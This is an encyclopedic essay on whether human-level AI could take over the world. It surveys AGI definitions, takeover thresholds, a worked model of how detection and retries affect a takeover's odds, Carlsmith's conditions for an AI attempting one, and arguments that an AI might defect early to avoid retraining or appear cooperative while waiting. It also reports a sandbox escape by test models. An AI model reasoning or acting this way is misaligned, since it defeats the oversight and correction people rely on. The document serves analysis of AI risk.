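# Whether human-level AI could take over the world

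## What "human-level" and "takeover" mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. Discussion has centred on superintelligence, meaning an AI, or a group of AIs, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Whether a takeover would require superintelligence is unclear. AIs no more capable than people might succeed if there were enough of them, or if they already ran enough of the systems the world depends on. They might also fail, as every human who has tried to conquer the world has.

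The answer mainly affects how soon safeguards are needed. If human-level AI is enough for a takeover, the danger begins with the first such systems, and safeguards must be ready by then. If a takeover would require superintelligence, there is a period in which people live alongside human-level systems, can study them, and can perhaps use them to help work out how to control stronger ones. The value of that period depends on its length, which nobody knows. Some people think human-level AI has already arrived, which further complicates the question.

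### Which humans, and at what

The phrase "human-level" is vague. Aguirre (2025) objects in *Keep the Future Human* that it doesn't specify which humans or which of their capabilities. Most of the literature refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, but definitions of AGI differ widely in how capable a system must be to qualify.

The lowest standard in common use is the average person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing an AI with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, including reasoning and attention. One of the profiles it describes is a system that scores above the human median on all ten. Most people would not fit this profile, because they score below the median on at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on every one (a half multiplied by itself ten times). The true share is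 larger because people who are good at one tend to be good at others.

Other definitions compare AI with a more select group of people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses a scale with several levels, based on skilled adults: a competent system reaches their 50th percentile, an expert one their 90th and a virtuoso their 99th. The highest standard is expertise in every field. Aguirre's "full" AGI matches or exceeds top human capability, and combines it with breadth and the independence to act without supervision. No person is an expert in every field, so an AI that met this standard would be human-level only in the sense that, for each thing it did, some person could do it as well, and it would already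 be a good part of the way to superintelligence.

A more practical definition, between these, is an AI that could stand in for anyone who works remotely. From here on, "human-level AI" means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a capable person can do from a computer. This excludes manual work and does not require genius, but the AI must be able to complete tasks as well as answer questions about them.

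All of these readings treat ability as a single quantity, but real systems are better at some things than others. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Musser separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI in the 1990s, told him that "the human level is an arbitrary point". There is no particular reason to expect a machine's abilities to stop improving at that point, or to all reach it at the same time.

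The scores in *A Definition of AGI* show what this does to an average. The test gives ten points to each of ten abilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of 2025, earned 57 points out of 100, with full marks in mathematics and nothing at all for storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the method on this ground, since adding up the points lets excellence in one ability conceal the complete absence of another. (A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, would have given GPT-5 zero.)

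Those scores are old, but newer models are still uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems far beyond most well-educated adults, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*; Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives 97.6%. ARC-AGI-3 instead tests models on small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must explore, guess the goal and plan a way to it. Humans can solve every game, and the roughly 500 people who supplied the human baseline were ordinary members of the public. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (the software that connects a model to its task).

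That comparison depends heavily on the harness. On the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. ARC Prize also ran it on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% on that harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra reached 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result without it. With the adapter, it also needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Astra's weakness therefore seems to have been mostly in retaining information between moves, and much less in working out unfamiliar rules. Whether it is at human level on this test depends on whether one grades the model alone or with its equipment. The equipped system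 is the relevant one for a takeover, because an AI that attempted one would use whatever it could get.

When a system's abilities are uneven, their average is also a poor guide to danger. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the company's "critical" level in cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that this level covers models that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A system could fall short of human level in several respects and still be dangerous if its strengths were the ones a takeover requires. It could also excel at most things and fail to take over because it lacked one ability, such as keeping a plan going for months. Researchers measure something close to this ability as a time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success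 rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

### The dispute over whether current AI qualifies

In February 2026 four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they argue that machines should be held to the standard people apply to one another, which does not require infallibility or mastery of every subject. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, of the kind Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. They hold that the best models have passed the first two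 tiers, and that critics who insist on the third have confused general intelligence with superintelligence. They concede that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

Some of the replies concern what goes on inside the machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, repeated an old counter-example in which a big enough look-up table of stored answers could get through any typed conversation, though nobody would call the table intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that statistical prediction of text is enough to explain how language models behave, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. This standard looks too strict, because a complete neuroscience would presumably explain human behaviour by its mechanism too, and people would still be intelligent. Neither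 objection affects whether AI could take over the world, since a program that can break into a bank's computers can do so whether or not it understands what a bank is.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, raises a more relevant objection, because it is partly about performance. It argues that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set their work and correct it. In one experiment it cites, models and people judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. That is a handicap for any system carrying out a long and risky plan, which depends heavily on knowing what one does not know. The paper's further claim, that models become brittle outside familiar tests, now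 looks weaker. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people, although those games are small worlds with fixed rules, and ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

The two sides may also not mean the same thing by the word. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and his three co-authors for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they were the same. Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noted at Daily Nous that they begin from a system able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and then call it bias when a critic brings up tasks that involve a body. This shift in meaning matters most for autonomy. They grant that present models do not form goals of their own, but answer that intelligence does not require it, giving the example of the Oracle of Delphi, who spoke only when asked. Even if they are right, an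 oracle that only answers questions is not going to take over anything by its own efforts, and it would not meet the remote-worker standard either.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, replied in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it. Brockman's claim is unproven under the definition adopted above, because high scores on hard problems and small games do not show that a system can do roughly any job a capable person does from a computer. Those scores do make it unsafe to assume that such a system is far away.

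### Takeover and decisive advantage

In this report, takeover means that AIs gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, so that people are dead, confined or unable to reverse what has happened. An AI that shut down a country's electricity for a month, or helped to start an epidemic that killed millions, would have caused a catastrophe, but it would not have taken over if the survivors could still switch it off and rebuild. In July 2026, it was disclosed that OpenAI models under test had escaped from their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a serious loss of control over particular systems, but it was not a takeover, because humans continued to run both companies and everything else.

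The definition also excludes a dictator who seizes power with the help of obedient AIs, because a human is in control. A slow transfer of decisions to AI is harder to classify. Aguirre writes about superhuman AI that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it", and a society that willingly handed over power would not be losing it against its wishes at that moment. The transfer becomes a takeover if people later want the power back and cannot get it.

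A related term, decisive strategic advantage, means a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) does not define the term, but it makes the idea more precise by distinguishing two positions a state might reach if its advanced AI gave it a new weapon. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue opponents in many ways, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberattack, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that limit, perhaps because it could locate every hidden submarine and missile launcher, and only this position is a decisive strategic advantage. The distinction also applies to AIs acting for themselves, which might win many contests with humans and still face someone able to destroy the data centres they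 run on.

Such an advantage also depends on the competition. An AI that might dominate a world with nothing comparable might fail in one full of rival AIs under human direction. This is one reason no level of ability guarantees a takeover by itself, and why the more useful notion may be takeover-capable AI, meaning AI able enough that realistic human countermeasures might no longer stop it.

### Ability, access and motive

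An AI's access is the computers, money, permissions, machines and people it can already use. Access is separate from ability: two equally talented people can differ enormously in what they can bring about if one is in prison and the other commands an army. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make this point about nations, writing that power will depend on both how capable AI systems are and how many chips there are to run them. With more chips, a company can run more copies of a trained model at once, where a copy is one running instance. An AI with modest access might use its ability to gain more, for example by earning money or breaking into other computers. But it needs some access to begin with, and anyone who starts from the premise that AIs already control weapons or power stations has assumed much of what they set out to show.

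Motive concerns whether an AI would try to take over, and people who agree entirely about what AIs could do may still disagree about that. Motive is easy to confuse with autonomy, which is an ability. A system can be capable of working for weeks without supervision and have no wish to rule anyone. The question of capability is what would happen if AIs did try to take over. Motive affects the answer in one particular way, because a plan that needs thousands of copies will fail if most of them don't want to take part.

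With these terms in place, the statement that human-level AI could take over the world turns out to cover three separate claims:

1. One human-level system could take over the world.
2. Many human-level systems, acting together, could take over the world.
3. A human-level system would soon become, or build, something that could take over the world.

The claim about a single system is the boldest, but most of the dispute is about the other claims. The claim about many systems depends on their cooperating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a well-organised network of human-level minds as a possible "collective superintelligence", so two people could agree on everything such a group could do and still disagree about whether human-level AI had done it. The claim about what comes next could be true even if human-level AI were harmless in itself. Someone who thinks that no number of such systems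 could defeat humanity may still think the danger starts when they arrive, if the systems would need only a few months to produce a successor that could.

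## How the threshold for takeover is defined

Ability comes in degrees, and there is no single moment at which a machine becomes strong enough to take over the world. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who describes general intelligence as "a spectrum" rather than something a system either has or lacks.

A capability threshold is a level of ability above which some outcome becomes feasible. People talk about thresholds because a gradual change in ability can produce a fairly abrupt change in results. In chess, for example, a player rated 300 points below an opponent can expect to take about 15% of the points in a long match, and a player rated 300 points above can expect about 85%. A program that gained a steady 50 points a year would go from the weaker position to the stronger one in 12 years. Its results would change from mostly losses to mostly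 wins without any sudden advance in ability. AI developers set thresholds for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, but a threshold for takeover is harder to define.

### Takeover-capable AI

In an online discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggested a definition of a takeover-capable AI. An AI meets this definition once plausible interventions over a few months in human-controlled institutions, such as companies and governments, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. By then, warning the world would be much less useful.

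An AI meets this definition if it could take over by itself in a way that intervention could not block, or if a group of humans could seize power with its help almost immediately and then resist anyone who tried to intervene. Greenblatt gave the example of an AI with a "rogue deployment" inside OpenAI, meaning that it runs there without the company's control. This would not be enough to make the AI takeover-capable if outsiders could defeat it by imposing better security on OpenAI. The second condition includes cases that fall outside AI takeover as defined earlier, because people would hold the power at the end. A system could be takeover-capable in Greenblatt's sense without being able to take over for itself.

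He proposed this wording after a reader objected that existing systems might already meet an earlier version, which assumed that nobody else had powerful AI. If a leading AI company could be certain that it would never have a competitor, it would gain a huge advantage as soon as it built better models, and might well have more than a 25% chance of taking over the world if it wanted to. That chance would come mostly from the lack of competitors, so it would be a poor measure of the AI's capability.

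The reader suggested requiring that the AIs themselves have a more than 25% chance of taking over. They could have human accomplices, or manipulate people who believed the AIs were assisting them, as long as the AIs ended up with the power. This definition clearly excluded the systems of the time, and it fits the ordinary meaning of AI takeover better than Greenblatt's. But nobody can measure the probability, since that would require running many takeover attempts and counting the successes. Two experts could therefore examine the same system and disagree about whether it met the threshold.

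The word "plausible" causes a similar problem in Greenblatt's version. The reader asked what plausible intervention would stop China from having a better than 25% chance of takeover if only China could build powerful AI. China could develop its own supply chains and move its factories and data centres underground, so other countries might only be able to slow it down. Unless delay counts as prevention, a large country with sole access to powerful AI might already meet the definition. Greenblatt replied that he did mean to count delay. He was trying to describe the point at which aggressive intervention by many parties might still come too late.

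Another option in the same discussion was to ask directly when an uncontrolled, power-seeking AI would become a catastrophe. This would mean comparing the chance of an AI-assisted takeover if developers acquired good judgement about this risk today with the chance if they acquired it six months from now. If the delay at least doubled the risk, the dangerous period would have begun. Greenblatt considered this even harder to reason about, although it has the advantage of tying the threshold to a decision that somebody has to make.

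Ryan Greenblatt has treated human-level and takeover-capable AI as separate milestones in his forecasts. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a running collection of his posts, he estimated when each would arrive, counting from the point at which AI had made AI research labour ten times as productive. His median was 1.5 years for AIs that could automate virtually all remote work, and 2 years for AIs so capable that an immediate takeover would be very plausible if nobody took countermeasures. Something close to human-level AI would therefore arrive roughly six months before takeover-capable AI. The estimate is old and rests on his judgement, but it shows that someone can consider the two distinct and still expect very little time between them.

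### Why the threshold moves

Greenblatt's condition that nobody takes countermeasures matters because, if takeover-capable means that humans could no longer prevent a takeover, the threshold depends on the humans as well as the AI. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* similarly notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

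The more access an AI has, the less capable it needs to be to take over. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, observes that anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence. An AI with that authority could do the same, although starting a war would not necessarily let it rule the world afterwards. Sotala also lists several reasons developers might deliberately release an AI, including competition, ideology, desperation and confidence that it is safe, although discussions of AI risk often assume that they will try to confine it. An AI could also gain control while officially confined. If it advised a corporation and had never been wrong, employees might be unwilling to risk their jobs by ignoring its advice.

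A model could also cross the threshold through ordinary use, without improving, if people keep giving it more to run. *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over* describes a company that has handed much of its work to AI and is still trying to oversee it. The AI writes so much of the company's software, so quickly, that it could evade the safeguards and use a large share of the computers without supervision. An outsider with the same ability would have to break in first.

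Better defences raise the threshold. Sotala gives the example of biological weapons, where the skill an attacker needs to pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend against an outbreak. The same should be true of computer security and of AI companies' monitoring of their own models.

Other AIs can also serve as a defence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that there is no discrete threshold for superintelligence. The United States would not automatically become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before China. The outcome would depend on the gap between the two countries' capabilities, and China would probably keep its power if its AI always remained nearly as good. If the same reasoning applies to a contest between AIs and humans, the relevant gap is between the AI that attempts a takeover and the best AIs that people can still trust. This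 assumes that the trusted AIs would side with humans.

### Which abilities count

The threshold also has several dimensions, because a takeover would depend on some abilities much more than others. Yampolskiy claims that an AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, and that outperforming humans in a few strategic domains is enough. He states this in his conclusions without much argument, but the rest of his paper gives some reason to take it seriously. He mainly argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, and his examples include narrow programs that can do things no person could learn to do, such as working out a password from the sound of typing. Tests that compare AIs with people on human tasks would miss an ability like that.

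The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar standard in his work on power-seeking AI. He focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give real power in today's world, such as scientific research, business and military strategy, engineering, hacking and persuasion. Sotala calls such abilities "crucial capabilities". He argues that superintelligence is alarming because it would by assumption include whatever a takeover requires. An AI with only those abilities would be just as concerning, even if it was "dumb" in other respects. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the longer work behind his summary, Sotala says that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. The fact that intelligence has many dimensions is therefore not a reason to dismiss superintelligence, since an AI would only have to excel on the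 dimensions needed for a takeover.

It is harder to say which dimensions those are. Sotala concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and says there are probably others. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* instead proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at taking strategic action in the real world. This involves predicting how people and organisations will behave, persuading them and building coalitions, and acquiring resources under a plan that lasts for years and adapts as circumstances change. An AI with these skills could make up for many of its weaknesses by hiring people, for example to solve a Rubik's Cube.

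Hiring cannot make up for every weakness, however. An AI that was poor at programming could buy software, but it could hardly buy the judgement to know whom to trust with its plans or the ability to keep a secret for two years.

One reader of the proposal objected that the standard would keep rising. AI tools make people better strategists, so an AI might never surpass the best human groups, however powerful it became. The reply was that a rising standard is acceptable, and that people could in principle stay ahead, although an AI could adopt many of the same tools. Another reader imagined a strategically gifted agent on a laptop with very little money, and doubted that humanity would be lost. The reply was that such an agent would not qualify, because strategic action depends on resources and circumstances as well as reasoning. This is reasonable, but it makes access to resources part of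 the definition of ability, which makes it hard to ask how much of each a takeover would need.

The abilities needed to cause a disaster also differ from those needed to take over. Sotala says an AI has a "major strategic advantage" if it is powerful enough to threaten a global catastrophe, which he defines as serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI that destroyed itself along with civilisation would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. EA Forum likewise notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since it might require security against every existing or future attack.

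This weakens the case for a low takeover threshold. Sotala chose his three crucial capabilities mainly because an AI could use them to do major damage, and they might not be enough to govern what was left or keep the power stations running. Yampolskiy's claim about danger is easier to believe than the same claim about takeover. A catastrophe could still lead to a takeover indirectly. Sotala suggests that it could disrupt institutions so badly that governments would find it harder to plan and cooperate, leaving them less able to deal with the next AI that got out of control.

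### An illustration with 50 steps

A simple calculation shows why the threshold might be steep. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many steps a takeover would involve or how reliably an AI could carry them out. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the AI has the same chance of success at each, regardless of how the others went. The chance that the whole plan works is then the chance of success at each step raised to the 50th power.

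The plan works 0.5% of the time at 90% reliability, 7.7% at 95%, 60.5% at 99%, and 95.1% at 99.9%. Most of the increase comes between 95% and 99%, a difference that a short test could easily miss. On a test of 20 tasks, a 95% reliable AI would make one mistake on average, but more than a third of the time it would make none and look just like a 99% reliable one.

Real plans usually allow some retries. Suppose an AI that is 90% reliable at each step can notice a failure and try once more, and the failure does no other harm. It then fails a step only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, and its chance of completing the plan rises from 0.5% to 60.5%. With more retries, success largely stops depending so steeply on per-step reliability, and even a fairly unreliable AI would eventually complete the plan.

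The steepness returns if a failure can alert the humans. Suppose the AI can retry each step as often as it likes, but people detect half of all failures, and any detected failure ends the takeover attempt. At 90% reliability, each try has a 90% chance of success, a 5% chance of an undetected failure and a 5% chance of a detected one. The AI therefore completes each step 90 times out of 95, and all 50 steps 6.7% of the time.

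| Reliability per step | No retries | One harmless retry per step | Unlimited retries, but half of failures end the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 60.5% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 88.2% | 27.3% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 99.5% | 77.7% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | over 99.9% | 97.5% |

If people detected every failure, the last column would match the no-retries column. If they detected only a fifth, the AI with 90% reliability would succeed 33% of the time instead of 6.7%. Access to money and computers has a comparable effect. An AI that already had what it needed might skip 30 of the 50 steps, which would raise its chance of success from 7.7% to 36% at 95% reliability with no retries.

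Humans cannot take detection for granted. Greenblatt was the main person analysing transcripts for an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Agents that had run for several days had produced more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, and the investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools to make sense of them. The tools' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators were also working after the event, whereas people facing a takeover attempt would have to notice the failure in time to stop it.

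The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely. An AI that misjudges how people will react to a threat may repeat the mistake on its second try, and other copies of it may make the same mistake. Retries would then help much less than they do in the table. A plan may also have only two or three difficult steps and many that are nearly certain to work, in which case the chance of success would rise more gradually with ability.

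### When an AI would try

All of this concerns whether a takeover attempt would succeed, but an AI might make its first attempt at a different level of ability. Carlsmith has set out what an AI would need to make an attempt rationally. He counts an AI as seeking takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover.

Some of his prerequisites concern planning. The AI must be able to compare plans and carry them out, and planning must govern what it does, since a language model might be able to plan well but produce most of its text in some other way. It must also stick to its plan, unlike the many people who resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. Finally, it must consider takeover as an option, whereas a person going out for coffee does not consider whether ruling the world would make getting the coffee more certain.

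Others concern its goals. The AI must care about producing some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to help. If it only aims to deliver coffee within five minutes, and conquering the world takes longer than that, a takeover wouldn't help it.

The remaining prerequisite is that the AI's incentives favour attempting a takeover. Carlsmith divides these incentives into five factors: how satisfied the AI would be with its best alternative to takeover, how much it values the result of a successful takeover, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, how likely it thinks it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes the prospect of failing.

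A simplified version of his comparison fits into one line. Let *S* be the value that the AI places on a successful takeover and *F* the value it places on a failed one, in both cases after subtracting for anything it objects to doing. Let *B* be the value of its best alternative, and *p* its chance of success. Then it will try if

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

which means that *p* must be greater than (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*). If success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and the alternative 60, it needs a better than 60% chance before it will try. If the alternative is worth only 5, a 6% chance is enough.

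Carlsmith's main criticism of the classic arguments for AI risk is that they skip this comparison. They assume an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways, so *p* is close to 1 and the possibility of failure hardly affects the AI's decision. In an example he takes from Bostrom, an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world to check repeatedly that the paperclip exists. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the plan would look much less attractive. A human-level AI would face far larger risks, so what it wanted, and what it was unwilling to do, would strongly affect its decision.

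*Can the AI afford to wait?* gives a reason why a weaker AI might not wait until it was stronger. Further training could change its goals, and its developers could modify it or abandon it for a better model. Any of these could be as bad for its present goals as defeat. The AI would therefore have to weigh how quickly its chances of success were improving against how quickly it was likely to lose its goals or be replaced.

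Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is only a 10% chance that it will still be running with the same goals by then. Waiting gives it a 6% chance. If it cares only about taking over, it does better by acting now, even though it will probably fail. The threshold for trying is then well below the threshold for succeeding. The post calls the least capable system that might make a serious attempt the "minimum viable takeover AI", and speculates that it could be clearly below human level at many intellectual tasks and superhuman at many others.

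Competition can have the same effect. Sotala describes two AIs that could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has an incentive to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. An AI's first hostile act might only be an attempt to reach a position where it could act more freely and hold off stronger AIs later, rather than a bid for world power.

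There are several objections to this argument. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* pointed out that an AI with poor odds could do more than fight or hide. It could trade with people, seek legal rights, or publish arguments for its values that might still have influence after its developers deleted it. The post's author agreed that takeover becomes much less interesting when it is unlikely to work. These options raise *B* in the inequality. The AI might also expect its successor to have similar goals, or find a way to protect its own goals during training, though the post cites doubts about how feasible that would be. It also may not reason this carefully. Another commenter expected some early systems to break out too soon and others to wait too long. A third commenter thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave quite rationally.

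The argument about waiting therefore shows that early takeover attempts are possible, but not that they are likely. Most would presumably fail, and people might learn from them, though some failures could still be terrible. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many weak AIs rebel despite low odds of success because each expects a stronger rival to appear, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

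An AI willing to wait for better odds would give less warning. If its chance of success rose from 1% by one percentage point a day and it would act only at 90%, it would appear cooperative for 89 days. Even if its developers measured its abilities accurately throughout, they might not know when it would act, because that would also depend on how it valued success, failure and the alternatives to attempting a takeover.

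## The case that human-level AI would be too weak

Billions of people have had human-level intelligence, and none has taken over the world, although several have tried. This suggests that a single AI with the abilities of a capable person would fail too. It might do worse, since it would start without money or legal rights. But the strength of this argument depends on why the humans failed, because an AI would share only some of their limits.

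### Why no human has taken over the world

*How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an online post, goes through the possible reasons one at a time. Its example is a hypothetical AI that is about as good as a person at understanding the world and making plans, and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

Some of the reasons concern motive. Most people don't want to rule the world, and many who do would find the effort exhausting or the risks frightening. The AI in the example has no objection to ruling, and there is no particular reason to expect a machine to get tired. The risks might still deter it, since an AI with poor odds of taking over may do better by quietly making paperclips.

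The other reasons concern ability. A brilliant strategist can die in a car accident, and people can't inspect or edit their own brains, or restore an old version if an experiment goes wrong. An AI is even more fragile at first, because deleting files is easier than killing a person. Once it has copied itself to other computers, it is much harder to destroy, and it can test changes on a copy. The author doubts that modifying itself would help it much at first. If it worked like current AI systems, it would have to be as good as professional engineers to improve itself, and it would progress about as fast as they do.

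People seeking power also get in each other's way. The post compares the pursuit of power to an efficient market, in which somebody quickly takes any opportunity. People who get ahead usually need helpers, who want a share of the gains, and others unite against anyone who gets too far ahead. A human-level AI that started an online business would face the same competition as any other business, probably including some from equally capable AIs. If it managed to kill everyone, it would then have to maintain its own power supply and replace failed hard drives itself.

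The AI therefore escapes several limits of the human body and mind, but few of the limits that other people impose, which seem to have mattered more in practice. Napoleon and Hitler failed because coalitions of other countries defeated them, and a lone human-level AI would have no obvious way to avoid the same outcome.

One commenter on the post suspected that luck was the main obstacle. Vladimir Putin became the ruler of Russia, but perhaps a hundred other people started with similar resources and ambitions and at some point backed the wrong side. On this view, a would-be ruler of the world faces something like a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of ending the attempt. The chance of getting past all of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. The commenter concluded that a single AI would fail, but that one of a thousand ambitious AIs might succeed. With these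 numbers, though, there is only about a 4% chance that any of a thousand separate attempts would succeed. It would take about 16,000 attempts to reach even odds, and people would presumably become more vigilant well before then.

History may also be a poor guide. Another commenter pointed out that, for most of history, armies and messages travelled too slowly for anyone to conquer the world within a lifetime, so the period in which a person could have done it is short. A third noted that would-be dictators usually take over an existing state, which other people spent centuries building, and there is no world government to take over. Better technology might remove that obstacle, because a ruler with capable machines would depend less on the cooperation of other humans.

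Small groups have also sometimes defeated much larger ones. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a force of 168 men, and the Spanish went on to conquer an empire of millions. They were no more intelligent than the Incas, but they had horses and steel weapons, gained many local allies, and faced an empire weakened by disease and civil war. Human-level intelligence can therefore be enough for a conquest if the attacker has large advantages of other kinds, though the example suggests that success depends mostly on those other advantages.

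### Where human power comes from

The researcher Katja Grace develops this last idea into a general argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She disputes the claim that AIs somewhat more capable than the most capable human would overpower humanity. Her arguments, so far as they succeed, should apply even more strongly to human-level AIs.

Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because other people made discoveries and passed them on, and because banks, the internet and other institutions let huge numbers of people work together. His own intelligence contributes very little. Grace adds that even within one society, geniuses live much like everybody else.

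If Grace is right, an AI only a little cleverer than a person should not be able to invent much by itself. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace allows that some achievements depend on the best individual. If a mathematical problem is slightly too hard for every living mathematician, humanity as a whole can't solve it either, and the first AI that can has overtaken everyone at once. Some parts of a takeover might be like this, such as finding a flaw in a well-defended computer system, but equipping an army is not.

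One reply is that a modern AI would be in Bob's position rather than Alice's, because it could read most of what humanity has written. Grace largely accepts this. Some knowledge is harder to get from reading. People also learn by copying one another, and a factory embodies ideas that its owner may not be able to explain. But her best guess is that AIs would easily beat humans at absorbing what others know and at coordinating.

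Her more durable point is that what people can do with this inheritance depends on their place in society, including whether they have a job, whether anyone listens to them, and whether they can own things. Humans can decline to give AIs any of this. An AI's earnings would normally go to its owner, so even an AI that did extremely valuable work might never build up a fortune. Grace also expects people to avoid using AIs where trust matters, because nobody can be sure what an AI's values are.

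This assumes that AIs would have to wait for permission. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no permission to use its systems, and people without legal standing have always been able to steal. But larger thefts lead more people to search for the thief, and stealing a password is much easier than taking control of a country. An AI without rights could probably gain some resources illegally, but it is less clear that it could keep enough of them for long enough to take over the world.

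Grace also doubts that intelligence reliably defeats other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule over them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also matter, and AIs may start with little of each.

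The evidence about IQ is weaker than it looks, because it compares people who are all fairly similar. Grace answers that human ability varies more than one might think. In chess, she estimates that about 2,000 rating points separate the best and worst players, and AI took from the 1950s until 1997 to go from amateur play to beating the world champion. But someone who is excellent at chess may be ordinary at everything else. An AI in the top few per cent at every kind of work would have a combination of skills that no person has. One of Grace's readers objected that most studies stop at an IQ of about 130, whereas the richest people may well score higher. None of this changes the result for an AI that is only as able as a typical capable person, since there are already a great many such people.

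Her last point in this group is about headroom, or how much better than humans it is possible to be. Nobody can improve on perfect play at tic-tac-toe, a cleverer designer can't make a fork twice as good, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people already do. Other tasks have plenty of headroom, especially those limited by thinking speed or those where humans use clumsy methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators. In a conflict, as the same reader pointed out, even a small lead over an opponent can be decisive, so there may be no practical ceiling on how much it helps to be slightly better at tactics. Lack of headroom therefore limits what superintelligence could do in some fields, but it gives little protection in a contest for power.

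### Humans with tools, and the limits of planning

An AI trying to take over would face people who have AI of their own. Grace notes that an AI artist might have seemed astonishingly fast compared with a human artist of 2015, but barely faster than one in late 2022, who could use image generators. She suggests that humans with "tool" AIs, which do specific tasks on request and don't pursue goals, might keep up with AIs that act for themselves. An independent AI could switch between its abilities more smoothly, just as someone who can multiply in their head does so more readily than someone who has to find a calculator. That advantage matters for quick decisions, but less for large and important ones, where the extra effort of using a separate tool is relatively small.

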